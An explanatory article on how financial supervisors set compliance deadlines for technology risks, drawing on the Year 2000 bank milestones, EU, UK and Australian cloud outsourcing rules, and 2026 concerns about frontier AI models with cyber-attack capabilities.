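# How supervisors set compliance deadlines for fast-moving technology risks: fixed dates and capability triggers

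## What a supervisor decides when it sets a compliance deadline

A compliance deadline is the date by which a firm must have done what a public authority requires. If the danger behind the requirement stays roughly constant, the authority mostly has to weigh making the work cheaper for firms by allowing more time against protecting the public sooner. If a technology makes the danger grow from month to month, the authority also has to guess how large the danger will be by the time firms comply. Authorities faced that problem in the late 1990s, when computers could not handle the year 2000, and have since faced it with cloud computing and quantum computers. In 2026 they face it with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

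In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software that banks and others depend on. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

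### Supervisors and their instruments

A supervisor is a public authority that oversees named firms continuously and can demand changes from them. Prudential supervisors, such as the European Central Bank (ECB) and the US Federal Reserve, monitor the soundness of financial firms. Sectoral supervisors do similar work in a single industry, such as aviation or nuclear power.

Supervisors watch banks unusually closely because the public backs them. Opening a 2019 hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Mike Crapo said that banks receive deposit insurance and access to central bank loans, and that the agencies expect them to operate safely and soundly in return. Much of the communication between banks and supervisors is confidential. Tahyar (2019), a bank lawyer, objected in Senate testimony that the legal framework is public while supervision happens in private, at the discretion of staff.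 Because of this confidentiality, outsiders often cannot learn what deadline a supervisor gave a bank or whether the bank met it.

The force of a deadline depends on the kind of document that contains it. A law applies to every firm in a class. *The taxonomy of ECB instruments available for banking supervision* (Bax and Witte, 2019) explains that in EU banking only the legislator, together with the European Commission and the European Banking Authority, can write such general requirements. The ECB may issue its own regulations only where the legislator has left it room to do so. A binding decision usually names one bank, which must comply and may challenge the decision in the EU courts. A supervisory expectation is a standard that a supervisor says it will use to judge firms, but it does not have the force of a rule. Expectations appear in guides, some reports and letters to chief executives.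 American agencies make the same distinction in a final rule in the Federal Register (2021), under which supervisory guidance, unlike regulations, does not create legal obligations.

In practice, the distinction between binding and non-binding documents is hard to maintain. Bax and Witte concede that a bank may well treat a guide as binding unless the ECB makes clear that it will consider each bank's circumstances, and EU judges look at a document's content rather than its title. The EU's General Court has since applied that test to a communication about the Spanish bank Santander's tax assets. PwC Legal reports that the court found binding legal effects in what the ECB had regarded as an informal message, though the order decided only whether Santander could bring the case.

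The ECB has tried to make its expectations look less like rules. By June 2026 it had reviewed about 130 of its publications and discontinued around 40, according to an ECB press release (2026). In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that departing from a guide should not in itself provoke a supervisory reaction, but that a non-binding guide still matters in practice.

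Supervisors set deadlines in documents that are not strictly binding chiefly because they can do so without waiting for a legislature. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked the largest euro-area banks for a plan by 31 October 2026. She could do this by letter because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk in financial firms, already imposed binding duties. Where no such law exists, the force of a deadline set by letter depends almost entirely on the supervisor's standing with the firm.

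### Four choices inside a deadline

A supervisor setting a deadline decides whether the firm must deliver a plan, a process or a result. An action plan is a written account of what the firm will do, with resources, owners and dates. A firm can produce one in weeks, and the supervisor can immediately confirm that it has arrived, but delivering it makes no system safer. A result, such as removing every unsupported machine from the network, does protect people, but the supervisor must know in advance which result to require, and with a young technology it often does not. A process, such as continuous scanning for software flaws, works better when problems are unexpected, but the firm may keep excellent records of its scans and fix few of the flaws it finds.

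US bank supervisors have recently moved away from demands about process. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

A supervisor decides what determines the deadline. The simplest choice is a calendar date, which stays fixed whatever the technology does meanwhile. The time to comply can also run from an event, such as an inspection that finds a weakness or the discovery of a flaw in a program. Or it can run from the point when someone measures, or the law presumes, that a technology has reached a stated level of ability, which makes the duty a capability-triggered obligation. Such a trigger spares firms the cost of preparing for a danger that never comes, but it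 depends entirely on the measurement. Supervisors often have to measure a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for the risk. A bank's capital ratio is a proxy for its health, and the computing power used to train an AI model is a proxy for what the model can do. A supervisor who distrusts the proxy can add a backstop date, when the duty takes effect even if the trigger has not been met.

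Firms need time to do the work of complying, and a capability trigger does not shorten that time. If the work takes a year and the measurement gives six months' warning of harm, the duty will take effect six months too late, even if the measurement is accurate.

**Who must comply.** Smaller firms usually ask for more time, with some justification. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), ESRB staff point out that part of the cost of defence is fixed, so licences for defensive tools, staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank proportionately more. They add that small banks have more trouble finding specialists. The new American rule requires the agencies to adjust their demands to a bank's size, complexity and activities. As risk rises, examiners may act on smaller harms and may ask for more.

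Attackers do not spare firms for being small, however. In one of the hypothetical scenarios in the same ESRB report, criminals first target smaller banks and crypto firms with weak security because they are easier to rob. Extra time for small firms is easiest to defend where a failure would stay inside the firm, and much harder where many firms share suppliers and software, as European banks do.

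**Consequences of a missed deadline.** In the United States, an examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore, or issue a "matter requiring attention", which it must address. A formal enforcement action is more serious than either. A new rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only if the bank has broken a banking law, or has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to cost the insurance fund money.

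This argument is familiar when applied to a bad loan book. It looks more difficult to make about a slow patching process that no attacker has yet exploited, although the rule lets examiners reason from "reasonably foreseeable conditions", and they can cite the recent record of AI models as evidence.

A supervisor that sets a compliance deadline also decides how much discretion to leave the examiner. FDIC procedures had told examiners only to consider escalation, but after two bank failures in 2023, FDIC officials said they would expect examiners to require it in certain situations, according to RegReport's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024).

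### The delays before anyone is safer

The published deadline covers only part of the time people are exposed to a risk. The supervisor first has to notice the risk and then write the demand, which may involve legal review, internal approval and consultation. Firms begin to comply only after that, and the time they are given is usually the only part of the delay they hear about.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that failed in March 2023, left an unusually full record of all three. Its troubles were financial, but the sequence would look much the same for a technology risk. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not do enough to get the weaknesses they identified fixed quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, dated the earliest concerns about Silicon Valley Bank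 and another failed lender, Signature Bank, to 2018. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) suggests that unclear procedures for moving from a mild concern to an enforcement action may have held the Federal Reserve back.

Writing an enforcement action can also take too long. Supervisors downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022, started work on an enforcement action in August and had not finished it when the bank collapsed about seven months later, according to the GAO chronology in RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). During those months, supervisors "continued to accumulate evidence of widespread weaknesses", according to the Federal Reserve, quoted in Bank Director's *Expect Examiner Escalation*. In a second report titled *Bank Supervision*, published in November 2024, the GAO noted that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable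 standards on governance and risk management, and thought this may have delayed stronger action.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average of its peers, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Supervisors can also take time to confirm a repair. American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general has criticised examiners for closing findings several months after banks submitted proof of the fix. This delay does not leave a bank unprotected if the repair was sound, but it means the supervisor learns late of any repair that was not.

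AI models can improve a lot during seven months of drafting. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. The ESRB reports that models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and that by the middle of 2026 the newest models could complete all of it on the same budget. This may overstate the improvement a little, because it compares the older models' average result with what the newest models could do. Even so, a supervisor who began drafting in December based on that month's evidence would have published in summer a demand designed for much weaker attackers.

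Noticing a risk late does similar harm earlier in the process, because the supervisor then starts drafting from an outdated understanding of the risk. The standard can also become outdated during the compliance period, while firms are still working towards it. According to the ESRB, the time between the first exploitation of a software flaw and its widespread, automated exploitation is shrinking from weeks to hours. A bank that spends a year building a reliable three-week repair cycle may therefore meet its deadline and still be open to attack for most of each cycle.

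Compliance time is the easiest of the three delays for a supervisor to cut, because it only requires writing an earlier date. Supervisors are therefore tempted to make up for months lost in noticing the risk and drafting the rule by giving firms less time to comply. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the firms would have done with the extra time.

### Long notice and short notice

Firms with long notice can put the work into an ordinary annual budget and renegotiate supplier contracts at renewal. They also compete less fiercely for the same specialists. If every bank must finish in the same quarter, the engineers go to whoever pays most, and the banks left waiting are likely to be those that were already weakest.

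Haste also causes accidents, because each urgent change to a critical system risks breaking it. The ESRB describes the resulting dilemma for a bank, which can patch at once and endanger stability, or test first and leave a known hole open. It cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled computers around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to the Fortune 500 companies alone. No supervisor's deadline caused that failure, so it shows the damage a bad update can do but isn't direct evidence about the effect of a short deadline. Financial rules already require banks to test and validate changes before making them, so a supervisor that calls for speed may be asking banks to rush steps it told them to take.

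However, longer notice leaves the weakness in place for longer, and if the danger is growing, the last month is riskier than the first. Long notice also leads to less preparation than it seems to allow if firms put the work off until the final months.

Some evidence on postponement comes from the EU's carbon market, where industrial operators must hand in allowances each April to cover the previous year's emissions. In most years, an operator that is short of allowances can delay buying by using part of its next free allocation. This was not possible at the end of each multi-year phase, in April 2008, 2013 and 2021. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (2026) compares purchases in those Aprils with those in ordinary ones. Among operators with the same shortfall, those whose shortfall was small relative to their total obligation, and who therefore had the most room to delay,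 increased their April buying by about 30% more than the others. Across all operators with a shortfall, the average effect was small and could not be confidently distinguished from chance (a coefficient of 0.13, with a t-statistic of 1.5 against the usual threshold of about 2).

So the calendar did affect when firms acted, mainly for those that could wait at no cost. This finding applies only partly to technology risk. An operator can buy an allowance in minutes and harms nobody by waiting until the last permitted date. Replacing an old payment system, however, takes many months and leaves customers exposed until it is done. A bank that postpones the work may also run out of time to finish it.

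A supervisor who gives long notice can limit delay by setting interim milestones, which are dated steps before the final deadline. For example, a firm might have to inventory its systems in the first quarter and replace the most exposed ones in the third. The firm still has time to plan but less freedom to wait. The supervisor has to do more checking, because firms are unlikely to speed up for a milestone that nobody checks.

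## The Year 2000 date change: a deadline that could not move

American bank supervisors relied heavily on interim milestones to prepare banks for the year 2000. The danger arose because programmers had recorded years with two digits to save memory when memory was expensive. A typical bank program of the 1990s still stored a date as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, so 31 December 1999 was 991231. The next day would be 000101, which many systems would read as 1 January 1900. Programs calculated periods by subtracting one date from another. For a loan made in 1995 and due in 2000, such a program would subtract 95 from 00 and get a term of minus 95 years instead of five.

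Downey (1996), in *FFIEC Statement on "Year 2000"*, warned savings institutions (thrifts) that the fault could corrupt calculations of interest, due dates and pensions, or stop a system altogether. Downey, head of supervision at the Office of Thrift Supervision, was forwarding a June 1996 statement from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the five federal supervisors of banks, thrifts and credit unions coordinate their work.

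### Working back from 1 January 2000

In the June 1996 statement, the supervisors asked each institution to assess its risks and draw up an action plan. They recommended finishing reprogramming by 31 December 1998 to leave a full year for testing. Most large institutions probably knew about the problem by June 1996, but according to industry estimates only 30% were working on it.

Eleven months later, FFIEC's *Year 2000 Project Management Awareness* (1997) tightened the timetable. Supervisors had realised that banks with complex systems might need a year or more just to test their connections with other firms, so they wanted testing of the most important systems to be well underway by the end of 1998, rather than about to begin.

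The May 1997 statement divided the work into five phases. In the awareness phase, a bank's executives committed money and set up a team. In the assessment phase, the team identified everything the date change would affect, from cash machines to lifts and vaults with embedded chips. Programmers then corrected or replaced the faulty systems (renovation), tested them alone and with other systems (validation) and put them into use (implementation). The supervisors gave banks until 30 September 1997 to identify their mission-critical systems (those vital to a core business activity) and to decide which to repair first.

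The FFIEC's *Guidance Concerning Testing for Year 2000 Readiness* (April 1998) set dates for testing. It estimated that testing would take 50 to 60% of the time, money and staff banks needed for the whole project, because a correction in one program could disrupt many others.

| Date | What institutions should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 30 June 1998 | Written their testing strategies and plans |
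| 1 September 1998 | Begun testing internal mission-critical systems, if they processed data in-house |
| 31 December 1998 | Substantially completed that internal testing |
| 31 March 1999 | Substantially completed testing of mission-critical systems run by service providers, and begun testing with other outside parties |
| 30 June 1999 | Completed testing of all mission-critical systems, and substantially completed putting them into use |

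The last milestone fell six months before the date change. Hawke (1999), who headed the OCC as Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress that the supervisors had chosen it to leave time to deal with problems found in testing.

Banks had to test several dates besides 1 January 2000. The FFIEC's list included 9 September 1999, because many programs treated a row of nines as the end of their input. It also included 29 February 2000, a leap day, and 10 October 2000, the first date of the new century to need eight digits.

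### The GAO's criticism of late guidance and vague terms

The GAO reviewed the supervisors' work while most of these dates were still ahead. Brock (1998), in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, told a House committee in March 1998 that the supervisors had started late. They finished their first assessment of institutions in November and December 1997, although the GAO and the White House budget office had recommended finishing it by the summer. The delay left supervisors less time to check the later, harder phases and banks less time to correct any problems the examiners found.

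The supervisors were also late to explain how banks should do the work they recommended. In May 1997 they recommended that banks start writing contingency plans and checking on their software vendors, data processors and large corporate borrowers. They did not explain how to deal with vendors and borrowers until 17 March 1998, a week before the hearing. They promised guidance on contingency plans for the end of April, but it came out on 13 May (FFIEC 1998), a year after the original recommendation. Brock warned that banks might have done little while they waited, or taken steps that would not work.

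Brock also objected to the wording of the milestones. Banks were supposed to be "well into" assessment by the third quarter of 1997, and by the end of 1998 to have renovation "largely" completed and testing "well underway". The supervisors had not defined any of these terms, so two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same half-tested system. Their standard examination questions did not cover whether a bank had completed a given phase. The Office of Thrift Supervision had already written extra instructions to address this, and the FDIC and the credit unions' supervisor did the same after the GAO raised the problem.

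The three supervisors that the GAO had reviewed by then reported that over 5,000 institutions were not adequately addressing the problem. Most of these were credit unions (4,862 of more than 11,000), whose supervisor counted any that had fallen behind on even one early task. The rest included about 170 thrifts at high risk and over 200 banks that were not adequately managing their own risks. Another 500 banks depended heavily on outside suppliers but had not checked whether those suppliers would be ready.

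Supervisors were short of technical staff as well. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a September 1998 report on the Federal Reserve, the GAO noted that the Fed's small group of examiners had to follow 1,618 institutions, service providers and vendors. In testimony under the same title the same day, the GAO said supervisors still had to decide what would count as a year 2000 failure and how they would respond to one.

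### From advice to enforceable standards

Until October 1998 the milestones were supervisory expectations. On 15 October the four bank and thrift agencies turned the main ones into formal standards, which the OCC sent to national banks under the title *Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1998). The agencies issued the standards under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Congress had added that section in the 1991 law that also tied supervisory action to a bank's capital ratio.

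Under section 39, a supervisor that found a bank in breach of a standard could demand a compliance plan. The bank had 30 days to file it, unless the supervisor set a different date, and the supervisor then had 30 days to reply. A bank that filed no acceptable plan, or failed to carry one out, faced an order to correct the breach. The supervisor could ask a federal court to enforce the order without first holding its own hearing, and could seek fines if the bank disobeyed.

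US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect. The four agencies skipped this step under an exception for cases where consultation is impracticable or against the public interest, and invited comments afterwards. They had little choice with the December testing milestone only eleven weeks away, though they had first warned banks more than two years earlier. The waiver probably did banks little harm, because they had known the testing dates since April and a bank whose supervisor had already accepted its plans did not have to write new ones.

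The agencies issued the standards as guidelines, so when a bank broke one, they could choose whether to demand a plan, use a different sanction or give the bank more time. If they had issued regulations, section 39 would have required them to demand a plan from every bank that broke a standard. This discretion was useful when a bank was a few weeks late with a minor system, but it also allowed a late bank to hope for leniency out of public view.

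The new procedure was slow given the time left before 2000. If a supervisor had demanded a plan on the day the guidelines were published, the bank could have taken until mid-November to file it, and the supervisor could have taken until mid-December to respond. The guidelines also did not apply to credit unions, the largest group of institutions behind schedule earlier that year, because section 39 covers only banks and thrifts.

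The agencies did add one useful requirement for banks that were behind schedule. These banks had to set trigger dates on which they would stop relying on the repair and activate a fallback, such as moving to another supplier. The dates had to leave enough time for the switch, so a bank that needed four months to change supplier could not wait until November 1999 to admit that its repair had failed.

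### How many banks met the dates

Examiners graded each institution as satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. A bank with a poor grade could lose approval for a merger or pay a higher deposit insurance premium, according to American Banker's *Capital Briefs*. By the end of May 1998, the FDIC had graded the 6,034 banks it supervised and found that 5,296 (87.8%) were satisfactory, nearly 700 needed improvement and 43 were unsatisfactory. American Banker's *Only Five Banks Left in Federal Regulators' Year-2000 Doghouse* later reported that 1,046 of all federally insured banks and thrifts were below satisfactory at that time.

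The grades improved during the rest of 1998 and slipped slightly in early 1999, when banks had difficulty with testing. FDIC chair Tanoue (1999) reported in *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector* that 10,042 of 10,379 insured banks and thrifts, or 96.8%, were satisfactory on 31 March. Big banks had the most trouble. Among national banks with more than $1 billion in assets, the share that needed improvement rose from 8% to 12% in three months, according to American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades*.

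By the final milestone on 30 June 1999, examiners rated 99.1% of 10,335 banks and thrifts satisfactory. The other 89 were all under enforcement action, FDIC officials told American Banker. FFIEC's *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999) gives a figure of 99% for all federally insured institutions, including credit unions. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress Made by Banks, Thrifts* (1999) reports that the proportion had reached 99.7% by 16 September. Late in the year only five banks were still rated below satisfactory, most of them for faults such as poor documentation.

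Supervisors had used mostly mild measures. By the end of March 1999 the FDIC had completed 552 corrective actions against institutions. In 379 cases the bank's own board passed a resolution to fix the problem, and in 141 the bank signed a memorandum of understanding. The FDIC requested only 22 plans under section 39 and issued ten cease-and-desist orders. Tanoue considered the actions effective because 488 of the 552 institutions later earned a satisfactory grade, although some of them would presumably have caught up anyway.

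Both agencies became stricter as the last milestone approached. The FDIC decided in April 1999 that it would generally seek a cease-and-desist order or action under section 39 against any bank graded below satisfactory. The OCC told examiners to grade a bank below satisfactory if it missed the 30 June date. Hawke let examiners make exceptions for a bank that would finish within two weeks, one that had many critical systems and only an insignificant number left to finish, or one that had done all the required testing and planned to do more.

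A bank could receive a satisfactory grade even if it had missed an earlier date. Weiss Ratings, a Florida company that grades financial institutions, surveyed banks and thrifts about the December 1998 milestone for repairing and testing internal mission-critical systems. Of the 909 that replied, 32% admitted missing it, according to PBN's *High-Tech News Briefs*. Supervisors had graded only about 4% of institutions below satisfactory. In reply, Hawke described such a survey as short and limited, and argued that some private ratings were misleading and unfair to banks.

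Yet the OCC's own figures were close to those from Weiss. Hawke testified that about 75% of national banks had fully completed their internal testing by 31 December 1998. The supervisors had asked only that testing be "substantially complete", and Hawke acknowledged that neither the OCC nor the FFIEC had ever defined the phrase. For the June milestone, he defined it as finishing within two weeks of the date. Much of the dispute therefore arose from vague wording of the kind the GAO had criticised a year earlier.

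Any bias in the survey may have favoured the banks. ESJ's *Banks Appear to be Getting a Grip on Y2K* (1998) reported that Martin Weiss, the company's chairman, had said of an earlier voluntary survey that better-prepared institutions were more likely to respond.

Members of Congress had noticed the same weakness. At the hearing where Hawke testified, chairman Jim Leach asked about "the elusive definition of satisfactory" (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *Finalizing Bank Preparedness for the Year 2000*, 1999). John LaFalce, the senior Democrat, complained that supervisors differed over key terms and that examiners within one agency applied them differently.

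The missed dates did little harm, because most late banks were only slightly late and the six-month margin was large enough to absorb the delays. By the end of March 1999, 95% of national banks had finished testing their internal critical systems. About a quarter missed the March date for testing with outside service providers, but Hawke expected nearly all of them to finish within weeks.

### Whether the effort was excessive

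Organisations reported hundreds of computer faults after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. Quiggin, an Australian economist, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the worldwide spending on preparations, as much as $500 billion in total, had been wasted. He pointed to countries and organisations that had few problems despite preparing little. Italy's official year 2000 body, for example, did not meet until February 1999. Small businesses in the United States and elsewhere also had little trouble, although surveys had shown that many were unprepared.

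Quiggin thought most organisations should have "fixed on failure", waiting for a program to break and then repairing it, except for a few mission-critical systems that had to be available continuously in real time. He argued that the evidence for this policy was available before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began handling dates in the following year, yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system.

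He attributed the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and would be blamed for any failure, while one who recommended a full repair programme could always credit the repairs if nothing failed.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it necessary. The committee listed real faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system. It thought that countries that started late had learned from those that started early, and had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Many organisations had also set their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix. Official reports probably missed many faults, since 32 countries reported no incidents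 although reliable news services had found many there. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong.

Quiggin answered some of these points. Italy used computers widely, so a lack of technology could not explain why it had so few problems. And if engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices to remove the danger, latecomers could not have avoided it cheaply by borrowing other countries' experience.

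Neither side was neutral, since the committee had spent two years urging organisations to prepare and Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* says that the committee avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent, and that no other government, private or academic body had examined the question since.

The case against the spending is strongest for embedded chips and small firms. The committee reported that late testing suggested a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, down from earlier projections of 2 to 3%. The case is weaker for banks, because the supervisors' testing milestones concentrated on mission-critical systems, some of which, such as payment networks, fall within Quiggin's exception. Italy did repair critical systems, by Quiggin's account, though critics thought it did too little, so it is a poor example of doing nothing.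 Its experience supports a smaller and later programme, which a bank supervisor might reasonably have considered for less urgent systems.

The banks' tests support parts of both arguments. They found real faults, most of them quick to repair, which suggests that a single bank could often have waited for its systems to fail and then fixed them. It would have been much riskier for thousands of banks to do this at once, because those whose systems failed on the same morning would all have needed skilled programmers, and the supervisors had warned in 1997 that these were scarce.

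Some of the spending also had lasting benefits. According to FFIEC's *Lessons Learned from the Year 2000 Project* (2000), banks finished the project with full inventories of their systems, closer oversight of vendors and more realistic contingency plans. Many had written formal testing standards for the first time. The supervisors were assessing a programme they had run themselves, and they did not estimate what the gains were worth.

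### Why this deadline was easier than most

The supervisors knew exactly when the danger would arrive, and no bank could lobby to postpone it. The supervisors therefore planned largely by estimating how long each stage would take, adding a margin, and counting back from 1 January 2000. They did not have to estimate how the danger would grow, because a two-digit year would cause the same error whether a bank found it in 1996 or 1999.

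The fault also stayed fixed once a programmer had corrected it, unless someone installed new software that brought it back. Banks therefore worked through a finite list of systems. An attacker, by contrast, can look for a new weakness after a bank has closed the old one.

Banks could also test their systems in advance by setting a separate computer's clock to 31 December 1999, letting it run past midnight and checking whether the program still calculated interest correctly. Examiners could then ask for the test results instead of relying on a manager's assurance. Such a test could miss a fault in another firm's system, so supervisors also required tests between institutions.

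Even with these advantages, the supervisors misjudged how long the work would take. They had to bring testing forward in 1997, and in 1999 Hawke reported that it was still taking longer and costing more than banks had expected. They could recover from these mistakes because they knew how much time was left. A supervisor who does not know when a technology will become dangerous cannot tell whether a six-month margin is ample or has already run out.

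## Cloud outsourcing: rules with long transition periods

In the 1990s a large bank usually ran its main programs on its own computers, so it could schedule most of its year 2000 repairs itself. During the 2010s banks began moving programs and data to the cloud, renting storage and computing power in data centres owned by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By the end of 2022, 108 of the 109 large euro-area banks covered by the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) used cloud services, and 103 used them for critical functions.

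A bank that wants a cloud provider to work differently has to negotiate with it. Supervisors in the EU, the United Kingdom and Australia therefore gave banks years to comply with new outsourcing rules, and often allowed more time for existing contracts.

### Why supervisors worried

Many banks rent cloud services from the same few companies. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervision in the EU, warned in its *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017) that a large provider could become a single point of failure. According to the ECB, about half of what large euro-area banks budgeted for critical services from outside companies went to 20 suppliers, although that figure covers all outsourcing and not only the cloud.

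Banks also had trouble inspecting their providers. A cloud company keeps many customers' data on shared machines, so an inspection for one customer can put another's data at risk. It sells much the same service to everyone and has little reason to rewrite its contract for one bank. The preamble to the European Union's DORA notes that financial firms often struggled to negotiate rights of access and audit, and sometimes could not enforce the rights they had.

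Leaving a provider can be harder still, because banks build their programs around its tools. In the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of these were also hard to bring back in-house.

Supervisors could do little about any of this directly, because they had authority over banks but not over the companies that served them. A supervisor that disliked how a provider handled its backups could press the bank, which could then press the provider. No supervisor was responsible for the risk that one provider's failure would disrupt hundreds of banks at once.

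### The European sequence

EU banks had followed general guidelines on outsourcing since 2006. The EBA published its cloud recommendations on 20 December 2017 and applied them from 1 July 2018, a little over six months later. It asked banks to get written rights to enter a provider's premises and inspect its systems, and to plan how they would leave the provider. Banks had to keep a register of all their cloud contracts and record in it whether each provider would be easy, difficult or impossible to replace. Providers had to notify a bank before changing subcontractors, but the EBA thought it too burdensome to require the bank's consent.

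The EBA had found that uncertainty about supervisors' expectations was discouraging banks from using cloud services, and it hoped clearer guidance would make them more willing to do so. The recommendations had limited legal force. Banks and national supervisors had to "make every effort to comply", but a national supervisor could decline if it gave reasons, and the recommendations placed no duties on cloud providers.

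On 25 February 2019 the EBA published broader guidelines that absorbed the cloud recommendations. New contracts had to meet them from 30 September 2019, while banks could update older contracts at renewal, with a backstop of 31 December 2021. *EBA Final Guidelines on Outsourcing* (2019), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives both dates. After feedback from the industry, the EBA had delayed the start by three months and the backstop by a year. A bank that had not finished reviewing its critical contracts by the backstop date had to tell its supervisor how it planned to finish the review or leave the provider.

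There is a good case for setting separate dates for new and existing contracts. A bank can insist on audit rights before it signs, or choose another provider, but after it signs the provider can refuse to reopen the terms or ask for something in return. An early date for new contracts also stops the number of deficient contracts from growing while banks work through the old ones. A bank could have gained time by signing a long contract just before the start date, but the backstop limited that gain to 27 months.

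The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 24 September 2020, was the first version of DORA. The Commission argued that supervisors lacked the powers to monitor risks from technology providers, and that national rules were overlapping and inconsistent. It proposed that most of the law apply 12 months after entry into force, and that the duties on advanced testing, in which hired testers imitate real attackers, apply after 36 months.

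The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, settled on a two-year transition period for all duties. They signed the law on 14 December 2022, and it entered into force on 16 January 2023 and applied from 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). This doubled the time proposed for most duties and cut a year from the time proposed for advanced testing. They did not set a later date for existing contracts, so a contract from 2015 had the same deadline as one signed in 2025.

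DORA also required each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, used these registers to work out which providers mattered to the whole financial system. They published the first list of these providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). The list has 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

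The authorities can now demand documents from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, but that would be hard if the banks have no other provider to switch to.

### Britain's two dates and Australia's extra year

British authorities focused on whether a bank could keep its services running, whoever supplied the technology. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority opened the discussion in July 2018 and published final rules in March 2021. By 31 March 2022, each firm had to identify its important business services, such as payments or access to accounts, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption to the service it could allow before the disruption caused intolerable harm. By 31 March 2025 at the latest, it had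 to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible circumstances.

Firms had to set a target by the first date and meet it by the second. Supervisors had three years in between to challenge targets that looked too generous, which mattered because each firm set its own. The design also made banks less dependent on their providers' goodwill, because a bank whose provider refused new contract terms could still comply by building another way to deliver the service. The Bank of England asked firms to update outsourcing contracts signed before the end of March 2021 at the first suitable renewal after 31 March 2022, and set no final deadline for doing so.

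Britain dealt with the providers separately. Parliament created powers over "critical third parties" in 2023, and the supervisors' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. But the rules bind a provider only once the Treasury has designated it, and the Treasury had no deadline for doing so.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, published a paper on cloud outsourcing in July 2015. In July 2022 it issued a draft of CPS 230, its binding standard on operational risk. APRA planned to apply the standard from January 2024, but later moved the date to 1 July 2025. Contracts already in place on that date had to comply at their next renewal or by 1 July 2026, whichever came first. APRA also gave smaller firms an extra year to meet some business continuity requirements.

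| Jurisdiction | First cloud guidance | New binding duties began | Interval | End of transition | Total interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | December 2017 | January 2025 | 7 years 1 month | January 2025 | 7 years 1 month |
| United Kingdom | July 2016 | March 2022 | 5 years 8 months | March 2025 | 8 years 8 months |
| Australia | July 2015 | July 2025 | 10 years | July 2026 | 11 years |

The intervals in the table measure how long authorities took to replace general outsourcing rules with ones designed for heavy dependence on outside technology. They overstate how long banks went without rules. Australia, for example, had an enforceable outsourcing standard throughout the period, and APRA's 2015 paper explained how to apply it to the cloud. The British figures run from the Financial Conduct Authority's cloud guidance to resilience rules that cover much more than the cloud.

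### How ready firms were

A year after the EBA's backstop date, banks reported that 3,507 of their 29,022 contracts for critical functions, or 12%, still did not comply with the guidelines. The ECB warned that the true figure could be higher, since banks had assessed themselves. It used the reports to choose banks for closer supervision.

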